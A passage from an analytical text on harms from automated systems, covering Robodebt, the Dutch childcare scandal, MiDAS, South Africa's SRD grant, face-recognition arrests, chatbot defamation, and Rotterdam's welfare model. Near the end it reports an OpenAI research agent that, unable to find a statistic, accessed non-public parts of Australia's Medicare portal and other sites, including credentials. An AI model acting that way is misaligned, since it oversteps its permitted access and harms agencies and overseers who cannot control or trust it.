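The authority also objected to two uses of nationality outside the risk model, which people often confuse with the model itself. The first was storing records of dual nationality, which was never an indicator in the model. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision that fined the minister, records that the benefits system still held dual nationalities for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The tax administration could not establish how many of them were Dutch and had applied for childcare benefit.

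The second use was in the search for organised fraud, where staff did look up dual nationalities. In 2014, after an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they retrieved data on every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for any benefit, including 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit.

These practices took years to come to light. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, traces the authority's investigation to two complaints. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax administration was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefits. When the authority first asked, in 2017, the tax administration replied in writing that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. The director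 of the benefits office conceded only in April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

The minister accepted the findings in 2020, and in November 2021 the authority fined him a record €2.75 million. Out-Law News' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* explains that the authority set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach. In 2022 it imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over a separate register of suspected fraud, in which the tax administration had listed at least 244,000 people, but parents received no money from either fine.

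### What ruined the families

The harms that brought down the government went beyond manual checks and late payments. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official who reviewed a flagged file could label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. A missing signature on the nursery contract, or a shortfall in the parents' own share of the fees, was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid.

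Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The state advances 96% of that, or €14,400, and the parents owe the nursery the remaining €600 but pay only €400. A proportionate correction would be €192, the state's share of the unpaid €200, but the office could demand the full €14,400. This rule hit poor families hardest because they had received the most.

If an official had also marked the parents as fraudsters, any debt above €3,000 automatically counted as deliberate or grossly negligent, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International lists evictions, bankruptcies, illness and divorces among the results.

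In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By the autumn of 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received money. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many waited years for an assessment of their actual losses.

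Most of the recognised victims must have come to the office's attention in some way other than through the model. Amnesty International, whose whole report is about the model, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent about 3,100 to staff in the 31 months for which the authority could document the nationality indicator, and fewer than 7,000 even counting from the start of 2013. Some of those applications really were wrong, and some parents may have appeared more than once, so the number of victims among them would be lower still.

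A team known as CAF looked for organised fraud at nurseries and childminding agencies and followed up tips from the police, health services and colleagues. The team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores to add to a tip. According to the tax administration, the team did not use the scores to choose its cases.

The courts did not stop the recoveries either. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, accepted the rule that a family could lose the whole benefit over a small shortfall.

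Harsh law and harsh officials were therefore largely responsible for the families' ruin. Without the model, a random check that found the missing €200 could still have led to a bill for €14,400. If the law had allowed proportionate corrections, most parents with high scores would have faced a few weeks' delay and some paperwork. But the law and the officials' harshness don't explain which families the office looked at. When the model picked out a parent partly because she was foreign, the score and the law both caused her harm, just as several people's decisions caused Ruth's seven weeks without money. The authority did not have to count such parents, because it was judging whether the use of nationality was lawful, which doesn't depend on whether anyone lost money.

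### Robodebt

Australia's scheme used no machine learning. It rested on one fixed rule, simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose Mei earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office holds only her annual total. Officials compared such totals with the income people had reported to the benefits agency and, when the two did not match, could spread the total evenly over the year. For Mei, this gives A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

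Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A person who earns A$1,000 is then entitled to only A$100. Mei therefore appears to have received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

The average is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, but people who claim benefits for part of a year usually do so because their pay has changed. The rule was therefore least reliable for the people officials applied it to. Officials had also used averages before Robodebt, but they normally checked with employers first. The new scheme largely dropped that step. If Mei could not find payslips from a job she had left years earlier, the scheme used the average.

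The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that the Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims. Many victims were among the poorest people in the country, and the commission heard that the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

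In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that debts calculated from averages had no proper basis in the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled against individual debts for the same reason. The department did not contest these rulings in a higher court and did not change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other people with false debts had no way of knowing about them. In late 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt of this kind was unlawful, and the scheme ended in 2020.

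The Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Albanese quoted her words on the day of publication. He had political reasons to emphasise the finding, since his party had promised the inquiry while campaigning against the government that ran the scheme. According to the BBC, the inquiry's evidence showed that senior public servants who designed and ran Robodebt knew it was unlawful.

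That evidence led lawyers for the victims to reopen a class action they had settled in 2020, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Redress now totals about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was supposed to save. Most of that, A$1.76 billion, is cancelled debts and refunds of money people should never have had to pay. Compensation for the harm itself is A$587 million, or about A$1,300 each if divided equally among 440,000 people.

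Robodebt only just fits the definition of unintended harm used here. Unlike Ruth's agency, which gains nothing from its false flags, Robodebt's managers had a savings target, and a false debt that someone paid counted towards it just as a real one did. In the reopened case, the lawyers alleged misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers in ways that harm others. Robodebt still fits because an official can know that a scheme is unlawful without wanting to bill people who owe nothing, and the inquiry's evidence was more about what officials knew than what they wanted.

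The Dutch fraud teams had a similar incentive. Amnesty International reports that the tax administration had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to show that its new methods paid for themselves.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. Its error was much like Robodebt's. Employers reported earnings by quarter, and MiDAS could spread these evenly over the weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter appeared to have hidden income.

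Michigan's MiDAS system led to findings of fraud, not only debts as in Australia. When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default. The agency could then reclaim the money with a penalty of four times the amount, so a disputed $1,000 became a bill for $5,000 before interest. It collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

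The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers sued. Under pressure from federal officials, it also reviewed its past decisions. It concluded that 93% of the 22,427 automated findings in the first batch did not involve fraud. By the end of the review in 2017, it had reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

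The precision of the automated findings was therefore about 15%. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had received the right amount, since some people may have been overpaid through an honest mistake. Accusations that involved staff still failed 44% of the time, compared with 85% for automated ones. The difference suggests that human involvement helped, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

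The agency returned about $21 million, but that did not compensate people who had gone bankrupt or lost a home in the meantime. The state argued that they could not sue it for damages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that claimants could seek damages over their allegation that the agency had seized their property without giving them a fair chance to respond. The state settled the case later that year for $20 million, to be shared among about 3,000 people, although the agency had reversed some 44,000 findings.

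### South Africa's grant for people without income

The South African case concerns people who never received the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It is now worth R370 a month, about US$23. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that software checks each applicant's bank account and compares their details with government databases. Regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the software's result as final.

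The bank check could treat any deposit as a sign of income. A woman who borrowed R800 from her brother to bury a relative, or who received money on a neighbour's behalf, could appear to earn a wage.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, though the government estimated that the target group included 18.3 million people. Wits University attributes the drop to the new digital process. The drop alone does not show how many people the software wrongly turned away, because some may no longer have qualified and others may never have applied.

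*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports a more direct measure from campaigners, who argued before the appeal court that the database checks wrongly excluded people 33% of the time and that officials rejected 99% of applicants' appeals. If the error rate is anywhere near 33%, the 99% rejection rate means that the appeals process hardly works. Without that error rate, the rejections could also mean that nearly all the original refusals were correct.

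In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise both the grant and the income limit over time. Judge Leonard Twala went further than the Australian commission on intent. *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) reports that he saw an "ulterior purpose" in the system's design. If he is right, the exclusions were intended, and the case is one of misuse rather than unintended harm.

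The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). Three months later, the court had still not ruled, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, adds that the government has put off its plans for a permanent basic income until the court rules.

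### The reversed burden of proof

A state that claims someone owes money normally has to prove it. In all four cases, the software's output replaced that proof, and the accused had to disprove it, often without knowing what it was based on.

| Case | What people had to show | How long a correction took |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | That they had used the childcare and paid their own share in full | Model in use from 2013; minister accepted the findings in 2020 |
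| Australia | What they had earned in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | Scheme began in 2015; court ruling in 2019 |
| Michigan | That they had not lied, within ten days | MiDAS began in 2013; review complete in 2017 |
| South Africa | That a deposit or database entry was not income | Online-only rules from 2022; appeal pending in late 2026 |

This reversal weakens the agency's reason to reduce errors. If an agency has to verify a debt before collecting it, each false flag takes up staff time, so managers have a reason to improve the system. When the recipient has to do the checking instead, a false flag costs the agency almost nothing and may even bring in money. Precision can then fall very low without anyone at the agency noticing. The agency can also expand the scheme at little expense, which is how Australia could pursue hundreds of thousands of people for debts based on an error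 that an official with Mei's payslips would have spotted in minutes.

Claimants cannot always prove that an agency is wrong. Mei could have shown her payslips only if she still had them, and a Dutch parent could not correct an error that officials refused to name. An agency might answer that it cannot check millions of claims and that claimants know their own affairs best. This argument has some merit, and most benefit systems reasonably ask applicants for evidence. But a request for documents is only a nuisance if it comes before any penalty, and it is more harmful if the penalty can come first, as it could in Michigan.

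Appeals exposed these faults only in individual cases. The Australian tribunal reached the right answer in 2017, but each appeal settled one person's debt and left the rule in place for everyone else. Most people never appealed. Someone who receives an official letter about a debt tends to doubt their own records before they doubt the calculation. Smuha saw this difficulty in relying on individual complaints.

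Organisations that saw many cases at once could recognise the pattern. In the Netherlands, a childminding agency and a nursery knew that the parents losing money all had foreign backgrounds. In South Africa, a think tank and a campaign group brought the case. The agencies responsible were best placed to see the pattern, and the Dutch one denied the practice for almost two years.

Official inquiries reveal more about what happened inside an institution than any other kind of evidence in this field, because they can demand documents. Without that power, nobody would have learned that the Dutch reviewers were not shown why cases had been flagged, or that Australian officials had legal advice against their own scheme. Experiments can test whether people defer to a machine's output, but they cannot establish which officials read a particular memo.

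Even so, an inquiry depends on surviving records. The Dutch authority could not find out whether staff had run a monthly search of applicants by nationality, because the employee responsible had deleted the searches. He said he had deleted them to comply with data protection rules.

These four disasters also cannot show how common such harm is, because parliaments and courts investigate systems that have already caused an outcry, not those that work tolerably well. More than 40,000 Dutch victims have been recognised, but that total does not give the chance that a flagged parent had done nothing wrong, since nobody published how many of the model's flags were correct. Michigan could calculate that figure for its own system only because it reviewed tens of thousands of past decisions. For systems still in use, such as the welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, the figure has to come from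 an audit.

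## Individual cases: wrongful arrests, false statements and exposed data

Most people harmed by an AI system never have their case investigated by a commission of inquiry. A few sue, complain to a regulator or talk to a reporter, and the records of those cases can show step by step how one person was harmed. Some records establish more than others. A complaint gives one side's account. When a US judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge has only assumed that this account is true and found that the law could then offer a remedy. A settlement normally ends a case before trial, although the two sides may by then agree on most of what happened.

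### Arrests after a face recognition match

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The following March, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a blurred still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which turns a face into a set of numbers and looks for stored photos with similar numbers. The results from the state's collection of 49 million photos included an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who worked for a car-parts supplier and lived in a suburb with his wife and two daughters.

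The examiner sent the photo to the Detroit police in a report that warned, in capital letters, that it was only a lead and was not probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest. A detective put the photo in a six-picture line-up and showed it to a contractor who worked on the shop's security and had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and the police obtained a warrant.

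In January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams on his lawn in front of his family. He spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they could see that he was not the man in it. Nobody had asked him where he was at the time of the theft. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a result plus a line-up that followed directly from it. After a search, they may put a person in a line-up only if other evidence links that person to the crime. The city must train officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour (see the chapter on audits). It also had to review every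 case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement until mid-2028.

The settlement restricts line-ups because a face search makes them less reliable. Suppose only one face in a million could pass for the thief's in a blurred still. A collection of 49 million photos would then contain about 49 such faces, and the software would return the closest ones even if the thief's photo were not in the collection. An innocent man put in a line-up after such a search is there because he looks like the thief, and a witness will tend to pick him for the same reason.

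The likelihood ratio, which Pollanen used for risk scores, shows how much a face search can weaken a later line-up identification. In an invented example, a witness picks the real thief out of a line-up 60% of the time. If police found their suspect some other way, such as through a tip about stolen watches, an innocent suspect would look no more like the thief than the other five men do, and the witness might pick him 10% of the time. The ratio is 6, so an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If a face search found the suspect, he was selected because he resembles the thief, and the witness might pick an innocent man 50% of the time. The ratio is then 1.2, and an identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to only 55%. A judge who reads that "a witness identified the suspect" cannot tell which case applies unless the police explain how they found him.

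Even 1.2 may be too high for the Detroit case, because the contractor had no memory of the thief. She compared a photo with a video, much as the software had done, and the police then treated her choice as a second piece of evidence.

Similar cases are still reaching the courts. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent six months in jail and is now suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police used a face recognition result as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on the allegation yet.

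Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of passing a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let his suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects US officials from paying damages. It is still only an allegation that the detective had no evidence except the face recognition match.

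### "Only a lead"

Police forces usually answer that a match is only a lead, like an anonymous tip, and that officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. Florence's policy states this, according to Osorio's complaint, and so did the report that named Williams. Detroit's police chief at the time blamed Williams's arrest on poor detective work. He also estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. The estimate was off the cuff, but he wanted to keep the software, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its errors.

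This is sound advice. Tips that are wrong nineteen times in twenty can still be useful if officers rule out the false ones with little effort, by checking alibis or phone records, and a face recognition search may identify an offender when police have no other clue. Police also arrested innocent people because of mistaken witnesses long before they had face recognition.

The rule against arresting people on a match alone is less convincing as a defence of what police forces do. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence against them. It had found records detailed enough to check at only 23 departments. When so many forces break the rule, it may be too hard for a busy detective to follow with a photo of a man who looks guilty. The chapter on experiments with people covers automation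 bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Detroit's settlement deals with the problem more firmly than a printed warning, because it bars police from going straight from a match to a line-up and a court can enforce the ban.

### How many wrongful arrests

In June 2026 a Florida man sued several law enforcement agencies over an arrest he blames on a false facial recognition match, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) describes his arrest as one of more than a dozen linked to the technology in recent years. The Washington Post had counted at least eight in early 2025.

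The true number of wrongful arrests after face recognition matches could be close to a dozen or many times higher. An arrest is counted only if the person finds out that police used face recognition, clears their name, and then sues or finds a reporter. If police had wrongly arrested 400 people, and one in five found out about the search, half of those proved their innocence and a third of those went public, the count would be about 13. It would also be 13 if police had wrongly arrested only 13 people and all of them had sued. The benefit records of North and South had the same weakness.

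The known cases are also unusual. Williams, Lipps and Osorio could all fight the accusation, and Osorio could show that he had been somewhere else. An innocent person with no alibi who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail is never counted. Most of the people in the earliest known cases were Black. This fits the measured error rates, but a handful of lawsuits could not have established the pattern on their own. No one publishes how many searches US police run or how many lead to arrests, so even an accurate count of wrongful arrests would not give a rate.

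One well-documented case can still refute a general claim. Williams's arrest shows that a written warning, a human examiner, a witness and the warrant requirement can all fail in the same investigation.

### Invented crimes and lawsuits

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so a neighbour might well have believed the answer. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. It argued that OpenAI had broken the rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data must be accurate, and it asked for a fine and an order to delete the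 false output.

Holmen's complaint relies on data protection law, which does not require him to show that anybody else saw the answer. Defamation law normally does, which makes it a better fit for Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025 over its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above Google's search results. The company says a summary stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar firms, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim, and it puts its losses at more than $100 million. Google replied that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it had fixed this one quickly.

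A screenshot can easily document the false summary, but the losses are harder to prove because customers cancel solar contracts for many reasons. The company would need to show that those who left had read the summary and believed it. Neither Wolf River's suit nor the Holmen complaint appears to have led to a ruling on the merits.

Courts elsewhere have begun to decide such cases, with mixed results. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The only known recipient of the answer was a journalist who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and did not believe the story. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a Munich court ruled against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court held Google legally liable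 for the false claims, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Google was contesting the decision in June 2026.

The difference between a chatbot and a search summary may matter more in these two disputes than the difference in country. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has usually been shown a warning about errors. Someone who searches for a firm gets a summary without asking for one, above links that seem to support it. A search company can also argue that other people wrote the pages it links to, but its own software writes the summary.

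The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over its former chatbot, Bard. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports his allegations that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit. She acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot that falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but later dropped that case.

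Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model. If he is right, the harm was intended and belongs with misuse. His evidence is chatbot output to that effect, which is weak evidence because his own lawsuit alleges that the chatbot makes things up. Adams nevertheless declined to rule the theory out before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

### Why a false statement is hard to erase

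The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. Ruth's agency could comply by changing a line in her file, but a language model has no file on Holmen. It consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model can predict which words are likely to follow others. Each fact depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other facts.

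A false story may not have been in the training data. The model may have learned a few true details about Holmen's family, then continued with the kind of sentence that often follows a man's name, a small town and two boys in news stories. Deleting every document that mentions him from the training data would remove those details, but the model would still tend to invent the rest.

Developers have several partial remedies, the simplest of which is a filter that blocks answers containing a particular name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of an Australian mayor it had once falsely called a convicted criminal. Such a filter also blocks true statements about the person and about everyone who shares the name, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

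Another remedy is to have the model search the web before it answers. OpenAI had added web search by the time noyb complained, and ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb objected that the false association might still be in the model. The model must also interpret the search results correctly, and according to Wolf River, the links beside the summary did not support it.

A developer can also train the model further to stop producing the statement. This changes the weights, but it may damage the model's knowledge of related subjects, and it is hard to verify because people can ask about a person in endless ways. If the model still repeated the accusation in one answer out of 1,000 after this training, a tester who asked 300 questions would have a 74% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 300). The tester would need about 3,000 answers without the accusation to be 95% confident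 that the true rate was below one in 1,000, assuming the test questions resembled the ones people really ask. Retraining the model from scratch would be extremely expensive and might not help if the model had made the story up.

A regulator who orders "erasure" must therefore decide what counts as compliance. A low enough rate of false answers might suffice if the aim is to protect Holmen's reputation, but not if he has a right to accurate data as such, which is roughly noyb's view. OpenAI could reply that weights that never produce a statement about Holmen hardly contain data about him.

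### Private text in public places

Chatbots also expose true information, often because someone used an ordinary feature. In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to share a conversation could tick a box to make it "discoverable". Smaller text explained that the conversation could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, Fast Company journalists found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some about health, relationships or trouble at work. OpenAI withdrew the option almost immediately, conceding that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and worked to remove the pages from search results. By then a researcher had saved nearly 100,000 of the conversations. A few weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Grok's share button did not warn users that the page would be public.

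The ChatGPT users had technically agreed by ticking a box, but on Nissenbaum's account of privacy, that does not settle whether their privacy was violated. People who send a link to a friend expect the friend to read it, and ticking the box let anyone read it. OpenAI had also not asked the relatives, colleagues and former partners whom users had written about. How many people were harmed is unknown and would be hard to find out, because an employer who came across such a page would have little reason to mention it.

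Someone using a chatbot can expose data about people who may never have used one themselves. The Australian state of New South Wales was running the Resilient Homes Program for people whose houses had flooded. In March 2025 a contractor copied a spreadsheet about the applicants into ChatGPT. It had more than 12,000 rows and included names, addresses and some health information. The state government said it might concern up to 3,000 people. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, records that the state's Reconstruction Authority disclosed the upload on 6 October 2025, almost seven months later. The authority notified the state's privacy commissioner and restricted its staff's use of unauthorised AI tools. An independent review was under way when it disclosed the upload.

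The upload is not in dispute. Officials said in October 2025 that they had no evidence the data had reached the public. Under contextual integrity, the upload was already a privacy breach, because the flood victims gave their details to a housing scheme and a technology company in another country received them. Someone who defines privacy harm as the consequences of exposure, such as fraud or embarrassment, would call it a near miss. The chapter on laboratory tests covers whether a model trained on such a spreadsheet could later repeat its contents.

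According to the database's entry, "OpenAI and ChatGPT" allegedly developed and deployed the system that harmed the applicants, and those harmed also include the general public of Australia. But ChatGPT did nothing unusual. The contractor decided to paste the data in, and the authority had not prevented it. A tally that counted this case alongside a chatbot that revealed one user's conversation to another would be a poor measure of how often AI systems leak data.

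### The Medicare statistics portal

An AI agent with a research task can choose where to look for information. In June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its agents to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent had trouble finding the figure and first tried, unsuccessfully, to reach non-public data at a national health statistics institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it accessed non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

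OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", so it falls outside deployment in the sense used here. Drawing on the same statement, Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, that OpenAI did not intend to release it, and that it ran without all the safeguards of the public versions. The incident is still relevant because the test ran on the live internet, where a mistake could affect a real agency just as a released product's mistake could.

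Prime Minister Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". The portal publishes statistics such as spending totals. OpenAI's own review had so far found no sign that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

OpenAI's account of other details changed. In its first email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials such as login details. But its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The statement also described activity on three other Australian government sites, where OpenAI likewise reported no access to records about individuals.

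The delay is better documented than the breach, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first noticed the email nearly 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", and OpenAI apologised.

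The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and did not cover this kind of incident. Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, and the agent was still trying to answer a question about skin medicines when it read the portal's files. The review recommended that the government consider requiring companies to report such incidents within a fixed time.

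In November Albanese accepted all the recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose fines. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government has also agreed to consider changing the criminal law, which is hard to apply here because many offences depend on what a person knew or intended.

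Services Australia did not discover the breach, and no member of the public could have complained about it. OpenAI found it only when it searched what it described as billions of agent training and evaluation runs, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Comparing the four affected sites in Australia with the total number of runs reveals little without knowing how many runs had access to the live internet and how many intrusions the search missed. OpenAI could work out the first number from its own records, so it is better placed than anyone trying to count wrongful arrests from newspaper reports. The review mentions later disclosures of comparable incidents outside Australia by OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and predicts more.

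## Audits of systems in use: who gets flagged and who gets passed over

An audit examines a system's inputs, outputs and effects across everyone it scored, including people who never learned they were scored, whereas a lawsuit starts with a person who knows or suspects that the system harmed them.

### How auditors test a system

What auditors can learn about a system depends on what they can access. If they have the model, they can run data for any claimant, real or invented, through it. The source code and the list of inputs show what the developer chose to measure. Records of past cases show what happened to real people, but privacy law often prevents institutions from sharing these records. Auditors who have none of these can only submit test cases from outside, as researchers often do with hiring software.

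Suppose an auditor obtains the fraud model at Ruth's agency. She might first compare flag rates and find that the model flags 12% of claims from migrants and 6% of claims from everyone else. Migrants' claims might contain more errors, for instance because the forms are harder to complete in a second language. So she would also compare the model's error rates for the two groups, which requires knowing which claims contained errors.

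Another test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. The auditor replaces Ruth's irregular pay with steady pay and runs the model again. If the score drops from 0.83 to 0.74, the irregular pay was enough to put her over the threshold of 0.80. Repeating this for every claimant shows how much the input matters in general. But if irregular pay acts as a proxy for nationality, editing the nationality on a file may not change the score.

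The auditor can also check scores against later outcomes. If claims that score around 0.8 turn out to be wrong 30% of the time for citizens and 15% for migrants, the model overstates the risk for migrants relative to citizens. A full check also needs outcomes for people the model did not flag, but agencies seldom investigate those people.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them using a model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some only had to show bank statements, while investigators reportedly visited others at home, went through their laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

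Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom, which worked with WIRED magazine on the story, sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city also handed over the list of inputs, its own evaluations and, once court action became possible, the model file. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts of each variable in a web file. The reporters found the training data in that file's source code, row by row, without names. Rotterdam confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident.

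The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, languages spoken, the length of the person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It ran each person's data through 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and added up the results to get a score between 0 and 1.

Lighthouse Reports treated the top tenth of scores as high risk and tested every input in two ways. It compared real groups in the training data. It also scored two copies of the whole dataset that differed only in that input, for example one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. When only sex changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk. When only the inputs on Dutch language skills changed, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch.

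The two methods can produce quite different results. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but when the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. The effects of traits also added up, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high risk as a single Dutch man.

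The model was not very accurate. The city's evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks had found some breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the share of checks that find a breach, about 32% of the people the model flagged would have broken a rule, and roughly two in three would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a chart of the model's performance across all thresholds, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh for a 50% improvement, but the improvement looks small compared with what the investigations put people through.

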